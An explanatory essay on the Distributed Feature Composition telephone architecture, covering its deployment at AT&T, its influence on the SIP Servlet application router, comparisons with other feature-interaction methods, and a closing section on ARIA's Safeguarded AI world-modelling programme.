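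According to *Mid-call, multi-party, and multi-device telecommunication features and their interactions*, Call Blocking and Voice Mail need a copy for each incoming call, so they belong upstream of Call Waiting. Parallel Ringing belongs downstream because it should search for the subscriber only once; after she answers on one device, later calls should reach her there.

Do Not Disturb could go on either side of Call Waiting. Upstream, it questions every caller, while downstream it questions only the first, on the view that the subscriber has already been disturbed. The program is the same in both positions. Position also changes what is counted by a feature that limits a subscriber's telephone minutes. If two calls occupy the same ten minutes, a separate copy for each call would count twenty minutes, while one copy between Call Waiting and the telephone would count ten.

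Someone who answers a call may also place a new one during it. For example, a teenager might answer the phone and use Three-Way Calling to add somebody else. The Three-Way Calling box joined the usage in the target zone, so if it continued that chain, the new call would skip the teenager's source features, including a parent's block on certain numbers. DFC's *reverse* routing command prevents this by swapping the source and target addresses of an existing internal call and sending the new call through the subscriber's source features.

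When several calls share the connection to one telephone, their signals share it too, so the signals need call identifiers to let the telephone tell which call each one is about. Standard SIP makes this awkward because it doesn't allow a device to report "ringing" on a connection after reporting that somebody has answered, which a device may need to do when a new call begins on a shared connection.

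Under the 2011 scheme, Call Waiting and conferencing should go in one module instead of separate boxes when the subscriber is meant to be able to treat all calls equally. That module would have the information about waiting callers and unfinished conferences that the separate boxes could not share. Combining the features loses some of the modularity for which Jackson and Zave designed DFC, since a programmer can no longer change one without considering the other. The recommendation does not cover features that use several devices, such as one that moves a conversation to another phone and one that adds video on a television, because their functions are more distinct.

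### What people intend

Call ASAP connects its subscriber to another person as soon as both are free. It checks that the other person's phone is idle, then checks the subscriber's. It then calls the subscriber, calls the other person, and connects them. If any step fails, it waits a short time and starts again.

While Alice is on the phone, she and Bob each activate Call ASAP to reach the other. When both phones become idle, both features start at about the same time. Alice's feature calls Alice and Bob's calls Bob, so neither feature can then reach the other person. Both features give up, wait and try again together. Zave notes that this can continue even though both phones are idle between attempts.

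Alice and Bob want the same thing, and each feature follows its program correctly. Precedence can't help because it orders boxes on one routing list, while these features are placing separate calls. If each feature waited a random time before trying again, one of them would probably succeed, but DFC's rules don't require this delay, so the programmer of Call ASAP would have to add it.

In other cases, the caller and the subscriber want different things. Do Not Disturb lets a call through if the caller says it is important, so a salesman can get through by lying. If the feature blocked every call instead, a relative with a real emergency couldn't reach the subscriber. The architecture can ensure that the feature prompts the caller at the right moment, but it can't ensure that the caller answers truthfully.

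People's reasons matter even when nobody is dishonest, as when Alice forwards her calls to Bob and Bob forwards his to Carol. Separate addresses for people and telephones help there only if subscribers enter the right kind, because the router uses whichever address they enter.

### What formal methods can check

Formal work on DFC itself began early. According to *Distributed Feature Composition*, Zave's 1999 paper on telecommunication services defines DFC in Promela and Z, a notation based on set theory. Engineers can analyse Promela models with the model checker Spin. Like the 2003 proofs about routing, this work covers DFC's own mechanisms, not the behaviour of a whole service.

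Some faults in a service are recognisable even without a statement of correct behaviour. Zave considers inconsistency between features always bad, but says that nobody can define it precisely without knowing the language that describes the features and the operator that composes them. DFC's operator makes inconsistency hard to find, because any boxes that follow the protocol can form a chain, and the chain will always produce some behaviour. For example, if Voice Mail takes a message from a blocked caller, it breaks no rule of DFC, and no two statements contradict each other.

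Atlee complains that a serial order resolves conflicts without recording why. Many researchers have instead described features as rules that act on the state of a call, and composed them by putting all the rules together, so that a conflict between two rules reveals an interaction. *Mid-call, multi-party, and multi-device telecommunication features and their interactions* argues that such features share the entire state of the call, which can become arbitrarily complex as developers add more features. DFC features share only the internal calls between them, which "grow little in complexity even in complex feature sets".

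The reply is convincing for features that act during call setup, because they exchange few signals, but it is weaker for mid-call features. The same patent describes shared connections that must carry information about several calls, and recommends putting the features that need most of this information in a single module.

Researchers may be able to combine a serial architecture with automatic detection. *About Feature Interaction* describes a 2007 paper by Nejati, Sabetzadeh, Zave and others on matching and merging Statecharts, which diagram a program's states and the events that move it between them. The researchers compared the programs of different DFC features, and Zave thought this could lead to an algorithm for detecting some classes of interaction. Because the boxes share a protocol and have clear positions in the chain, such an algorithm can check for places where two programs respond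 to the same signal. An engineer would still have to decide which response the subscriber wants.

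## How did it perform in real telephone services?

AT&T used DFC in two large services, the public internet telephone service CallVantage and a teleconferencing system for its own staff. Most of what is known about the software's performance comes from the people who built it. They reported fast development, few faults in the features and, after years of work, acceptable speed. They did not publish a controlled comparison with another architecture.

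### From prototype to public service

Chris Ramming started a project in early 1999 to implement DFC on internet-protocol networks. According to *Distributed Feature Composition*, the team had a first version, BoxOS, running within the year. *An open architecture for next-generation telecommunication services* (Bond, Cheung and colleagues, 2004) describes BoxOS in detail. In early 2002 Gerald Karam started a second project, to build voice-over-IP services for clients within AT&T. His team built several prototypes and demonstrated some at industry meetings in the spring of 2003 and 2004.

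AT&T, then still a long-distance company, launched CallVantage in March 2004, partly to compete for local calls. Customers of Internet phone services like this plugged an ordinary telephone into a small adapter on their broadband line and paid $20 to $30 a month for unlimited domestic calls (Svensson, 2009, *AT&T to shut down Internet phone service*). The DFC team built CallVantage's advanced features, which ran on a separate server alongside the network's other equipment.

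By 2005, CallVantage had fifteen named features, and by default the programmers wrote one type of box for each. Bond and colleagues estimated that a typical call between two subscribers contained about twenty boxes. The count exceeds fifteen because the chain includes both subscribers' features and some features need several copies. One usage in their talk contains Ten-Way Calling, Mid-Call Move, Locate Me (which searches for the subscriber), and three copies of Answer Confirm, presumably one for each telephone that Locate Me tries.

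### Eleven features in two months

Two months after the project began, the team delivered eleven features for CallVantage's first customer trial, including Voice Mail, Parallel Find Me, Ten-Way Calling and Mid-Call Move. Bond and colleagues claimed that "all indications are that this speed is unprecedented". They also reported very few bugs in the feature code and said that adding and removing features in later releases had been easy.

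DFC could well have contributed to this. Eleven features make 55 pairs, and in many systems a programmer would have to study the other ten before writing any one of them. A DFC programmer needs to understand only the protocol between boxes, so several people can write features at once. The team analysed interactions while others were still defining requirements and writing code, instead of waiting to test a finished system.

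However, the two months don't include the work on BoxOS, which had been running since 1999, or on the earlier prototypes. Bond and colleagues say they reused features from previous services. This reuse is some evidence for DFC, because a box that contains no code for particular neighbours is easier to move to a new service. But a company adopting DFC for the first time would have no boxes to reuse and would probably take longer.

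The programmers were also unusually well prepared. Zave had co-invented the architecture and had been interested in feature interaction since 1982, and several of her colleagues had worked on BoxOS. To separate their skill from the effect of DFC, somebody would have had to give the same requirements to a comparable team using another architecture. The word "unprecedented" implies a comparison with earlier projects, but the talk doesn't identify those projects.

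The claim about bugs is hard to assess for similar reasons. Bond and colleagues gave no count of bugs and no rate from another system to compare it with. If the team found most bad interactions by analysing the design, part of the credit belongs to that analysis, although DFC may have made the analysis easier. Some interactions may also have gone unreported, since a subscriber whose call forwarding never takes effect may blame the settings.

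CallVantage was also a small test of DFC's ability to manage interactions. Its fifteen features form only 105 pairs, far fewer than in a telephone system with a thousand features, so one team could discuss every pair and agree on an order. CallVantage therefore doesn't show whether engineers could declare precedence for hundreds of features from different companies.

### Boxes as adaptors

The team used boxes for tasks that had little to do with features a customer would recognise, most importantly to correct the behaviour of other equipment. The DFC server had to work with voice-over-IP switches, gateways, telephone adaptors and media servers, all of which Bond and colleagues considered immature. Integration problems arose frequently and accounted for most of their maintenance work.

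If a gateway reports a busy line with a code that none of the features recognises, DFC programmers can put an adaptor box next to the gateway to replace the code with the ordinary busy signal. The rest of the chain then works as before. Without the adaptor, they might have to add the code to Voice Mail, forwarding and every other feature that responds to a busy line. If the manufacturer later corrects the gateway, they can remove the box.

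The team wanted these corrections to be easy to remove because it expected the equipment to improve. Bond and colleagues called them "decisions we want to back out of, not embed deeply in code". However, an adaptor can only correct a fault that shows in the signals or sound reaching it. It can't make a gateway send information the gateway doesn't have.

Other boxes, such as Click-to-Dial, connected the telephone service to the web, and some could read data stored there. Programmers also used generic boxes as parts of complex features and made new box types by changing the parameters of existing programs.

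The integration problems kept arising after the launch, and the team could use adaptors to deal with them without rewriting the features. This is some of the more persuasive evidence in the record because it doesn't depend on a claim about unusual speed. But adaptors are also common in other kinds of software, so this doesn't show that a full DFC system is necessary.

### What the long chains cost

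If twenty feature boxes are connected in series between two telephones, the system has to set up 21 internal calls, consulting the router for each, before the second telephone can ring. If the second person is busy, the busy signal may pass back through all twenty boxes, even if none of them has anything to do.

Bond and colleagues said they had "struggled throughout the project" to improve the performance of what was still research software. By 2005 they considered its performance comparable to that of the alternatives, and said the penalty due to modularity was becoming negligible. They gave no timings in their talk, so it is unclear whether they meant the delay a caller notices, the number of calls one server can handle, or both.

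Telephone calls tolerate the delay from a long chain of boxes fairly well, because most signals occur when a call begins, changes or ends, and people are used to waiting briefly at these moments. Internet voice usually bypasses the boxes, so the chain need not delay the conversation itself. The same overhead might be a much bigger problem in a system whose components had to exchange data thousands of times a second.

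Bond and colleagues described DFC as "a radical and unpopular technology" from the perspective of the industry, including AT&T, because they had put modularity and composition ahead of performance and industry standards, above all SIP. They argued that SIP at the time could not support a call passing through two servers that each had a full set of features, whereas DFC could. They hoped the industry would respect composition more once it noticed this limitation.

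In the meantime they compromised. By 2005 they could run DFC inside a standard SIP servlet container, server software that runs Java programs for handling SIP messages. According to their talk, this made AT&T "happier".

### Why AT&T closed CallVantage

AT&T stopped signing up new CallVantage customers in the summer of 2008. In letters dated 17 April 2009, it told existing subscribers that it was shutting the service down. One subscriber wrote in the Los Angeles Times that his line would be disconnected on 17 November (*AT&T hangs up on Internet telephone service*, 2009).

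The company told Svensson that it was concentrating on other technologies. Since the launch, SBC, the local telephone company for much of the Midwest, had bought AT&T and taken its name. The combined company had its own local lines to sell and offered its newer internet telephone service only within its local area, to households with its U-verse television and internet package.

The Los Angeles Times argued that AT&T and Verizon, which closed a similar service in the same year, had neglected these products and then cited falling customer numbers as a reason to end them. *No More AT&T Callvantage* also blames weak commitment, along with the merger. AT&T did advertise CallVantage at some point, because the DFC team's 2005 talk included commercials made by the documentary director Errol Morris. Three of the talk's co-authors appeared in them.

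Nothing in these accounts suggests that the feature software caused the closure. The Los Angeles Times said that most technology surveys had rated CallVantage the best service of its kind. Radizeski (2009), in *AT&T Closing CallVantage Service*, wrote that he had used it since 2004 and that it had worked very well. The service also won two industry awards for its advanced features and voice quality. This praise came from people other than the designers, but it was for the whole product, and voice quality probably depended more on the network than on DFC.

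The number of customers is uncertain. AT&T's last published figure was 53,000 at the end of 2004. The DFC team's history gives 100,000 without a date, and Radizeski gives 150,000 at the time of closure without a source. All three could be correct if the service kept growing after 2004, but only AT&T's figure has both a clear source and a date.

### One teleconferencing service, two designs

After CallVantage, the team built the teleconferencing service that AT&T employees used. According to *Distributed Feature Composition*, it carried millions of user minutes each working day. Even one million user minutes, spread over ten hours, would mean an average of about 1,700 people connected at any moment. The service was therefore well beyond a laboratory demonstration, although it was narrower than a public telephone network with features from many providers.

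This project also produced the closest thing to a comparison between DFC and another framework. In *Experience with modularity in an advanced teleconferencing service deployment*, Cheung and Smith (2009) describe designing the service twice, once under an early implementation of DFC and once under the standard programming interface for SIP servlets. They pursued modularity and reuse both times, but the two designs were very different.

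Cheung and Smith attribute the difference partly to the frameworks and partly to the maturity of the project's requirements, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of DFC. Developers who understand a service better when they redesign it may divide it into different modules even with the same tools. Cheung and Smith were also AT&T researchers, and Smith had worked on CallVantage. Their experience suggests that a framework influences how engineers divide up a service, but it can't establish which framework leads to fewer bad interactions.

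They used what they had learned to propose guidelines for writing SIP servlet applications that work well together. By then, the servlet standard included some of DFC's ideas.

### DFC's router in a Java standard

The first version of the SIP servlet standard set an order for the rules within one application but did not specify which application should run first when several handled the same call. In January 2006, the software company BEA Systems proposed a new version through the Java Community Process, the body in which companies agree on Java standards. AT&T, Cisco, Ericsson, IBM and Sun supported it. BEA expected to finish that December, but the final version, SIP Servlet 1.1, did not appear until August 2008.

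The proposal, the Java Community Process' *JSR 289* (2008), asked for a way to combine applications "written by unrelated parties" on one call with good, predictable results, and for a formal distinction between services for the caller and services for the person called. It also asked that applications be able to indicate whether an outgoing call was new or continued an existing chain, which the old standard didn't allow.

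The central addition was the application router, which chooses the next application to handle a call, much as DFC's router chooses the next box. Cheung and Purdy (2008) say in *An Application Router for SIP Servlet Application Composition* that this disciplined composition promotes modularity and reuse and helps manage feature interactions. The application router also receives information similar to what DFC's router receives.

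| DFC | SIP Servlet 1.1 |
|---|---|
| feature box | SIP servlet application |
| source and target zones | regions for the caller's and the callee's services |
| commands such as *new* and *continue* | a routing directive |
| routing list in the setup message | state information supplied to the router with each request |

As in DFC, the applications need no information about how the router combines them. Alianza's *Application Router*, the documentation for one commercial container, says developers can therefore write applications independently and let an operator combine them later.

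The standard restricts the router much less than DFC does. According to Alianza, an application router may use any criteria, including addresses, the time of day and the contents of a database. An operator could therefore write one that looks up each subscriber's forwarding number, which DFC does not allow its router to do.

Every container must also supply a default router, which is simpler than DFC's. Its configuration file lists the applications for each type of SIP request. In Alianza's example, every request to start a call goes first to a call-barring application and then to one that finds the user's location. The default router has no conditional or per-user rules, so an operator who wants DFC's subscriptions has to install a custom router.

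As in DFC, the router can't make a badly written application transparent. The team addressed this problem with StratoSIP, a language for writing back-to-back user agents, which are programs that receive one SIP call and place another, as a two-port feature box does. *Abstractions for Programming SIP* calls such programs powerful but difficult to write correctly. StratoSIP has four abstractions derived from DFC so that programs written in it will combine easily at run time. It works inside SIP servlet containers, so developers can use it with the standard router.

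### Is the router still in use?

Oracle led the work on the next version, SIP Servlet 2.0, which appeared in April 2015. Eric Cheung, who had worked on BoxOS and CallVantage, was in the expert group. The proposal, the Java Community Process's *JSR 359* (2015), was mostly about keeping up with newer Java standards, working with other protocols and making applications easier to write. It also listed faster composition within a single container as a possible improvement.

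Companies still supply software that includes the router. Oracle released version 8.2 of its Converged Application Server in July 2025 (Oracle, 2025). Oracle's *Composing SIP Applications* says the server fully implements the version 2.0 process for selecting and combining applications, and tells developers to use it for all new work. Oracle now markets the server partly as a way to connect telephone calls to speech recognition and AI services.

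The current documentation for Open Liberty, a Java application server, also includes settings for the router. Open-source development elsewhere seems to have slowed. The code of one open-source container last changed in January 2024, according to its Ecosyste.ms record, *RestComm/sip-servlets*.

By default, Open Liberty's *SIP Application Router (sipApplicationRouter)* uses a custom router if the operator has installed one, and otherwise uses the default router and its fixed list. Product documentation is good evidence that the application router is still available, but it doesn't show how many telephone companies rely on it or how closely their applications follow DFC's rules.

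## How do other architectures prevent interactions?

DFC prevents some interactions by limiting what a feature can reach, and resolves others by the order of its boxes. Other architectures put the limits in the standard call model, in the operator that combines features, at the system's outputs, or in the algebra of a programming language. They differ in which faults they make impossible, how much someone has to know about the features, and what they give up.

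### Telephone standards

The Intelligent Network moved features out of telephone switches and into programs on separate computers. The switch follows a standard model of a call, in which the caller's half and the callee's half each pass through a fixed series of states. At certain points in the series, the switch checks whether a feature applies. If one does, the switch suspends the call, queries the feature's program and carries out the instructions in the reply.

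In the first version of the standard, only one such program could control half of a call at a time, so two programs couldn't give the switch contradictory instructions about the same half. But a subscriber who needed two features at the same moment couldn't have both unless somebody wrote them as one program. The rule also didn't prevent interactions between features on opposite halves, such as the caller's screening and the callee's forwarding, or interactions with features still built into the switch. According to *Telecommunications network system and method*, a model with two ends is also a poor fit for conferences.

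The IP Multimedia Subsystem (IMS), the standard that mobile operators use to carry calls over packet networks, can apply several features to one call in series. The operator stores a list of rules for each subscriber. Each rule contains a priority number, a condition on the SIP request and the address of an application server, a computer that runs features. A call controller works through the list from the lowest number to the highest. Whenever the request meets a rule's condition, the controller sends it to the rule's server, which normally returns it so the controller can go on to the next rule.

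If Call Blocking has the number 10 and Voice Mail has 20, a blocked call never reaches Voice Mail, as in a DFC chain with the same order. But each subscriber has their own numbers, so one can have forwarding before Quiet Time and another can have the reverse. DFC's precedence is the same for everybody.

Two servers never handle the same request at the same moment, but the standard guarantees little beyond that. The numbers don't show why the operator chose them, so an engineer who wants to insert a feature at 15 has to find out what the features at 10 and 20 do. The numbers order servers, not features, so two features on one server can interact in any way its software allows.

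### An operator that blocks conflicting actions

Hay and Atlee (2000), in *Composing Features and Resolving Interactions*, object to putting features in series because a feature may miss an event that an earlier one absorbed. Programmers also have to decide which events each feature absorbs, and may have to revise those decisions when they add another feature. In Hay and Atlee's design, all the features react to the same state of the call at once, and a composition operator determines which reactions take effect.

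The state is a set of facts, such as "B has put this call on hold". Each feature is a set of transitions. A transition has a guard, which determines when it is enabled, and actions that add or remove facts. A feature can also assert a weak invariant, a condition that should hold until the feature withdraws it. For example, during an emergency call only the emergency operator may put the call on hold or end it.

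The designers rank all the features by priority. At each step, the operator considers the enabled transitions in order of decreasing priority and selects a transition only if its actions

- do not contradict those of the transitions it has already selected, and
- do not break an invariant that belongs to a higher-priority feature.

All the selected transitions then take effect together.

Call Display shows the caller's number to the person called, and Call Display Blocking hides it. When A picks up the phone, A's Call Display Blocking asserts the invariant that nobody else on the call may see A's number. When B's phone starts to ring, B's Call Display has an enabled transition that would show the number. If Call Display Blocking has the higher priority, the operator does not select this transition. B's phone still rings, because ringing belongs to the basic service.

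If Call Display has the higher priority, B sees the number. Hay and Atlee say the invariant is then relaxed, meaning that it no longer holds but still constrains lower-priority features.

Because the features react together, they avoid some conflicts that DFC settles by ordering the features. For example, Return Call and a do-not-disturb Voice Mail could both react to an arriving call, since recording a number does not conflict with answering the call.

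Shared state also gives features information that they lack in a chain. For example, A's screening in DFC doesn't stop B from forwarding A's call to C, even if A's list forbids calls to C. In Hay and Atlee's version, forwarding returns A's half of the call to the state in which the system analyses a dialled number, now with C as the target. Screening reacts to this state again and ends the call. Zave thought the parent in her 1995 example should have this protection. However, target privacy is lost, since A's feature can now read B's forwarding number.

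The operator guarantees that contradictory actions never occur in the same step and that a low-priority action never breaks a high-priority invariant. This requires someone to rank every feature, and the features must share a vocabulary of facts. Hay and Atlee consider the vocabulary the greater threat to modularity. When a designer adds a new general kind of fact, older features still work, but their programmers may want to revise them to use it.

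Hay and Atlee also claim that their procedure lets the maximum number of features react, but it doesn't always. If one high-priority transition conflicts with two lower-priority ones that are compatible with each other, the operator selects one transition when it could have selected two. Hay and Atlee ranked the features in a standard telephone benchmark without difficulty and found the results reasonable, but they had not yet compared them with what users expect.

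### Separate code for each pair

The operator applies one general rule to every conflict. In *Feature-Oriented Programming* (1997), Prehofer proposed that programmers instead write specific code for each pair of interacting features. He called this code a lifter because it adapts ("lifts") the functions of one feature to the presence of another.

His example is a stack, in which a program adds and removes items at the top. A Counter feature keeps a count, and a Lock feature prevents changes. The stack's code refers to neither feature. One lifter adds one to the count whenever a program adds an item, and another makes the stack ignore additions while the lock is on.

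Prehofer adds the counter to the stack first and the lock last. When a program tries to add an item to a locked stack, the lock's code runs first and nothing changes. But a programmer could use the same features and lifters in a different order, with the counter outside the lock. The count would then increase before the lock stopped the addition, and the counter would show one more item than the stack contained. So programmers must still choose an order, even with separate code for each pair of features.

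For n features there can be n(n − 1)/2 lifters, or ten for the five features in Prehofer's full example. He accepts that these pairwise lifters handle most interactions but not all. An Undo feature, for instance, needs the stored data of every other feature, so he adds an auxiliary feature to collect it. He also had to choose whether undoing can reverse a lock or a lock also disables undoing, and he chose the second "for simplicity".

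This approach rules out very little, but its resolutions are explicit, unlike those of DFC. An engineer who wants to know why the stack ignored an addition can read the lifter. Apel and colleagues agree that such code is often easy to find, but they say that it breaks modularity and that in the worst case the number of such pieces of code grows exponentially with the number of features. Prehofer's language leaves a function unchanged if it has no lifter, so the program looks the same whether two features are independent or the programmer overlooked an interaction between them.

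Atlee suggests writing this kind of code only within a family of closely related features, such as the variants of cruise control. Unrelated features, such as cruise control and climate control, would get a default rule.

### One rule for each output

In *Variable-Specific Resolutions for Feature Interactions*, Bocovich and Atlee (2014) developed such default rules for vehicles. Features run in parallel and request changes to outputs such as brake pressure or steering angle, and a module called a resolver calculates a single result for each output. The resolver receives each request's value and category, such as "safety", but not the name of the feature that made it.

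The rule for brake pressure is as follows:

1. If there are any safety requests, ignore all others. Use the largest safety request if the car is steady, or the average if the car is swaying by more than a set threshold.
2. Otherwise, use the largest request that supports the driver's own braking.
3. If there are none of those either, use the largest remaining request.

Suppose Trailer Stability requests a pressure of 40 units and Stability Control requests 60. Both are safety requests. Automatic Braking, which shortens the stopping distance when the driver presses the pedal hard, is in the driver's category and may request 90.

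| Requests | Result if the car is steady | Result if the car is swaying |
|---|---|---|
| Trailer Stability 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Trailer Stability 40, Stability Control 60 | 60 | 50 |
| Trailer Stability 40, Stability Control 60, Automatic Braking 90 | 60 | 50 |
| Automatic Braking 90 | 90 | 90 |

In the third row, a driver who brakes hard gets less pressure than requested because the rule lets small requests from two safety features override the driver's large one. If this is a fault, it lies in the rule rather than the architecture, and an engineer could correct it without changing any feature. Bocovich and Atlee were mainly testing whether their language could express useful rules. They say of a similar rule for acceleration that, for their purposes, it doesn't matter whether they correctly understood how the features should interact.

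Bocovich and Atlee prove that the resolvers' outputs never conflict, but not that every rule works. The developer of each rule must therefore show that it gives exactly one result for any set of requests and leaves a lone request unchanged. The developer needs to understand the output, while a feature's programmer only has to put its requests in the right category. This division saves work, and a study of 24 automotive features, which form 276 pairs, needed only six resolvers.

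Results that are acceptable at each moment can still produce bad behaviour over time. Zibaeenejad, Zhang and Atlee (2017), in *Continuous Variable-Specific Resolutions of Feature Interactions*, simulated a car with its cruise control set to 100 km/h on a road with a 90 km/h limit. When the car exceeded 90, Speed Limit Control requested a lower speed. Once the car had slowed down, the request stopped and cruise control accelerated again, so the speed fluctuated around the limit. The ride became smoother when they had Speed Limit Control send an upper bound on the speed instead of a correction after each violation.

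They also let one resolver use another's result. For example, the speed resolver receives the planned steering angle, so it can slow the car for a bend. This works only if the information doesn't flow in a circle. Otherwise, the developer has to combine the resolvers or let one of them use old values.

The simulation contained 15 features and handled their conflicts well, but the researchers wrote the features themselves and tested only one pair of linked outputs. They also left out anti-lock braking and other features that improve a particular device. If two such features need the same brakes, Zibaeenejad and colleagues think no default rule is possible and leave the conflict to specially written control software. Both papers cite the braking fault in the 2010 Toyota Prius as a reason for their work. That fault involved anti-lock brakes, so it is the kind of interaction that the later design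 does not cover.

### Equations for network policies

Designers who use a resolver don't have to order the features. Atlee compares ordered and unordered methods. An ordered method such as DFC resolves even unforeseen conflicts, though sometimes in an undesirable way, and engineers have to reconsider the order when they add a feature. With an unordered method, they specify only the resolutions they want, but they need another way to find unknown conflicts. In a suitable language, a proof can show whether the order of two particular features matters.

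NetKAT is a language for describing what a computer network does with packets of data. Carolyn Anderson, Nate Foster and colleagues published it in 2014. Its simplest programs, or policies, are tests and assignments. The test *target = C* passes packets addressed to C and drops all others. The assignment *target ← C* changes a packet's target address to C. Policies combine in two ways:

- *p · q* applies p and then applies q to whatever comes out;
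- *p + q* gives a copy of the packet to each policy and combines the results.

We can use these to write small versions of three telephone features, where ¬ means "not":

- Screen = ¬(target = C)
- Forward = (target = B) · (target ← C) + ¬(target = B)
- Block = ¬(source = A)

Screen drops packets addressed to C. Forward redirects B's packets to C and leaves others alone. Block drops everything from A.

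The order of Screen and Forward matters. Suppose D sends a packet to B. In Screen · Forward, Screen lets the packet through because its target is still B, and Forward then redirects it to C. In Forward · Screen, Forward changes the target to C first, so Screen drops the packet.

The order of Block and Forward does not matter, and NetKAT's laws prove it.

| Policy | Why it equals the one above |
|---|---|
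| Block · Forward | |
| Block · (target = B) · (target ← C) + Block · ¬(target = B) | "·" distributes over "+" |
| (target = B) · Block · (target ← C) + ¬(target = B) · Block | two tests can change places |
| (target = B) · (target ← C) · Block + ¬(target = B) · Block | a test of one field can change places with an assignment to another |
| Forward · Block | "·" distributes over "+" |

The fourth line depends on Forward not changing the source. If Forward also replaced the source with B, A's packets to B would get past a Block that came later. Zave's constraint 1 rules out this kind of disguised caller.

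A program can check whether the order of two NetKAT policies matters, which DFC's router can't do for two boxes. NetKAT's laws are complete, meaning they can prove any two policies equal if both treat every packet alike, and a procedure can decide whether two policies do.

With the "+" operator, p + q always equals q + p, but this doesn't make the combination safe. In Screen + Forward, Screen drops its copy of a packet addressed to C, but Forward passes the other copy unchanged, so the packet still reaches C. Screening works only if Screen and Forward are composed in sequence.

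These proofs are possible because NetKAT leaves out most of what makes telephone features difficult. The basic language processes each packet without any record of earlier ones, so it can't express "take a message if nobody answers". Programmers still have to choose the right operator, and proving that two orders are equivalent doesn't show that either gives the result people want.

| Approach | What it makes impossible | Who must supply what | What is lost |
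|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Network, first version | two programs controlling half a call at once | engineers choose which program applies | features that need to act together |
| IMS | two servers handling one request at once | the operator numbers each subscriber's servers | any control over features on the same server |
| Hay and Atlee's operator | contradictory actions; low-priority actions that break high-priority invariants | designers rank all features and agree on a vocabulary | hiding one feature's choices from another |
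| Prehofer's lifters | very little | programmers consider every pair | the ability to add a feature without studying the others |
| One resolver per output | two final values for one output | an expert on each output writes its rule | a default rule for features that share a device |
| NetKAT | a wrong answer about whether order matters | the author chooses operators and states what to check | memory of earlier events |

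### Removed, or only predictable?

Removing one of the features is one way to test whether a rule has eliminated an interaction. In the braking example, Trailer Stability requested 40 and the brakes applied 60, but without Stability Control they would have applied 40. The two features still interact, because Stability Control changes the effect of Trailer Stability's request. The resolver has removed the conflict, because the brakes receive only one value, and has made that value predictable. Hay and Atlee's operator does much the same for Call Display, which shows the number if Call Display Blocking is absent but may not show it if Call Display Blocking is present.

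An architecture can remove an interaction completely only by denying one feature access to whatever the other depends on, as DFC does with private data. Hay and Atlee's design also does this in some places. Call Waiting and Three-Way Calling both put people on hold, but each records its holds as a separate kind of fact, so neither can cancel the other's. The emergency feature can still forbid every hold, because the design treats both kinds as subtypes of one general kind.

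A proof that order doesn't matter is weaker than this. Block and Forward can go in either order, so engineers can't get the order wrong, but Block still affects Forward by preventing A's packets from reaching C through it.

Predictability is often all that engineers need. If an interaction is useful, such as forwarding that overrides voice mail on a busy line, they want to keep it and be sure of the result. If it is harmful, a predictable result at least lets them find the fault in a test and correct the rule. But calculating the result requires all the requests. A driver doesn't have them, so the car may still brake less than the driver expects.

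A predictable result can also be wrong for every feature involved. Bocovich and Atlee's steering rule averages requests in the same category. If one feature steered left around an obstacle and another steered right, the average could send the car straight into it. *Safe Composition through Dynamic Feature Interaction Resolution* (2021) describes a similar danger, in which two safety features send conflicting acceleration commands and the car violates a requirement it would have met with either feature alone. Atlee (2019), in *Living with feature interactions (keynote)*, calls resolution strategies "imperfect and incomplete", although they can handle large classes of interactions.

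*Synthesis-Based Resolution of Feature Interactions in Cyber-Physical Systems* objects that priority lists and fixed strategies only choose between requests, which doesn't help if both requests are bad. It proposes that software synthesise a resolution instead. To recognise a satisfactory action, the software would need a statement of what the whole system must achieve. A car's designers may be able to write one for safe distances and speeds, but Zave found no equivalent for the telephone network.

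## What would the same rules ask of a library of world-model components?

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals for giving an AI system a quantitative safety guarantee, such as a proof that it will never cause a certain harm or an upper limit on the probability that it will. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define it by three parts:

- a **world model**, a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect the world;
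- a **safety specification**, a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable;
- a **verifier**, which produces evidence, ideally a proof that others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

Suppose a self-driving car must be able to stop within 93 metres from a speed of 30 metres per second. On a level road, a simple world model predicts the stopping distance as

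d = v² / (2μg)

Here v is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²) and μ is the coefficient of friction, which measures the road's grip. The verifier can confirm that the predicted distance is under 93 metres. If the model has the wrong value for μ, the proof is still valid, but the car may not stop in time.

A useful model of driving would need much more than this formula. Dalrymple and colleagues say it would also need models of the car's other parts, nearby people and vehicles, the weather, and human preferences. They expect experts to write some of these and machine learning to produce others. They also suggest combining approximate models as modules, much as physicists describe a fluid as molecules and a molecule as atoms.

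Dalrymple and colleagues argue that once researchers have good specifications and verification methods, checking each new AI system will cost less. A library of tested components could similarly save money by spreading the cost of modelling over many uses. But its users would face unforeseen interactions between components, as telephone engineers did between features.

### ARIA's programme in 2026

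The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds mathematical tools for this kind of modelling through a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. The programme's first director, David Dalrymple, set out to show that AI could work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) announced that AI companies' models had improved faster than he expected, so the programme would stop funding its own machine-learning research and widen its mathematical toolkit.

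According to the programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA later moved the programme's applications towards cybersecurity and cancelled a planned funding round for systems that combine software with physical processes. Existing projects of that kind would run to completion. Nora Ammann is now the director and Dalrymple a technical adviser. In the programme thesis of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann still names scientific modelling as an important application, with examples from climate, epidemiology and ecology. She expects the programme to end in late 2027.

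ARIA's world-modelling work so far consists mainly of theory and early software. In August 2026, *Safeguarded AI* listed 22 theory projects, of which 15 were active and seven had closed. Together they are meant to produce a single, dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, specifications and proofs. According to *Category Theorists in AI* (2025), one project aims to help experts and computers design an auditable model of the environment in which an AI system will work.

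The mathematician John Baez, an outside observer, reported in November 2025 that the programme had released most of the theory teams from its main project to pursue their own work. According to his post, Azimuth's *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), the main project would focus on core software, a general theory of building systems from smaller parts, and example applications. A 300-page account was due by September 2026.

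The software is at an early stage. *Safeguarded AI Meeting* (2025) describes a demonstration of CatColab, a modelling tool based on category theory, the branch of mathematics that many of the teams use to describe how parts combine. Patterson's design note for CatColab, *0001 Set-theoretic models of double theories* (2026), says that the tool's existing approach doesn't suit many scientific models, especially quantitative ones such as systems of differential equations, and proposes another. The programme is also developing Kolm, a database for proofs. The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview with Dalrymple, gives the end of 2027 as the date for usable tools.

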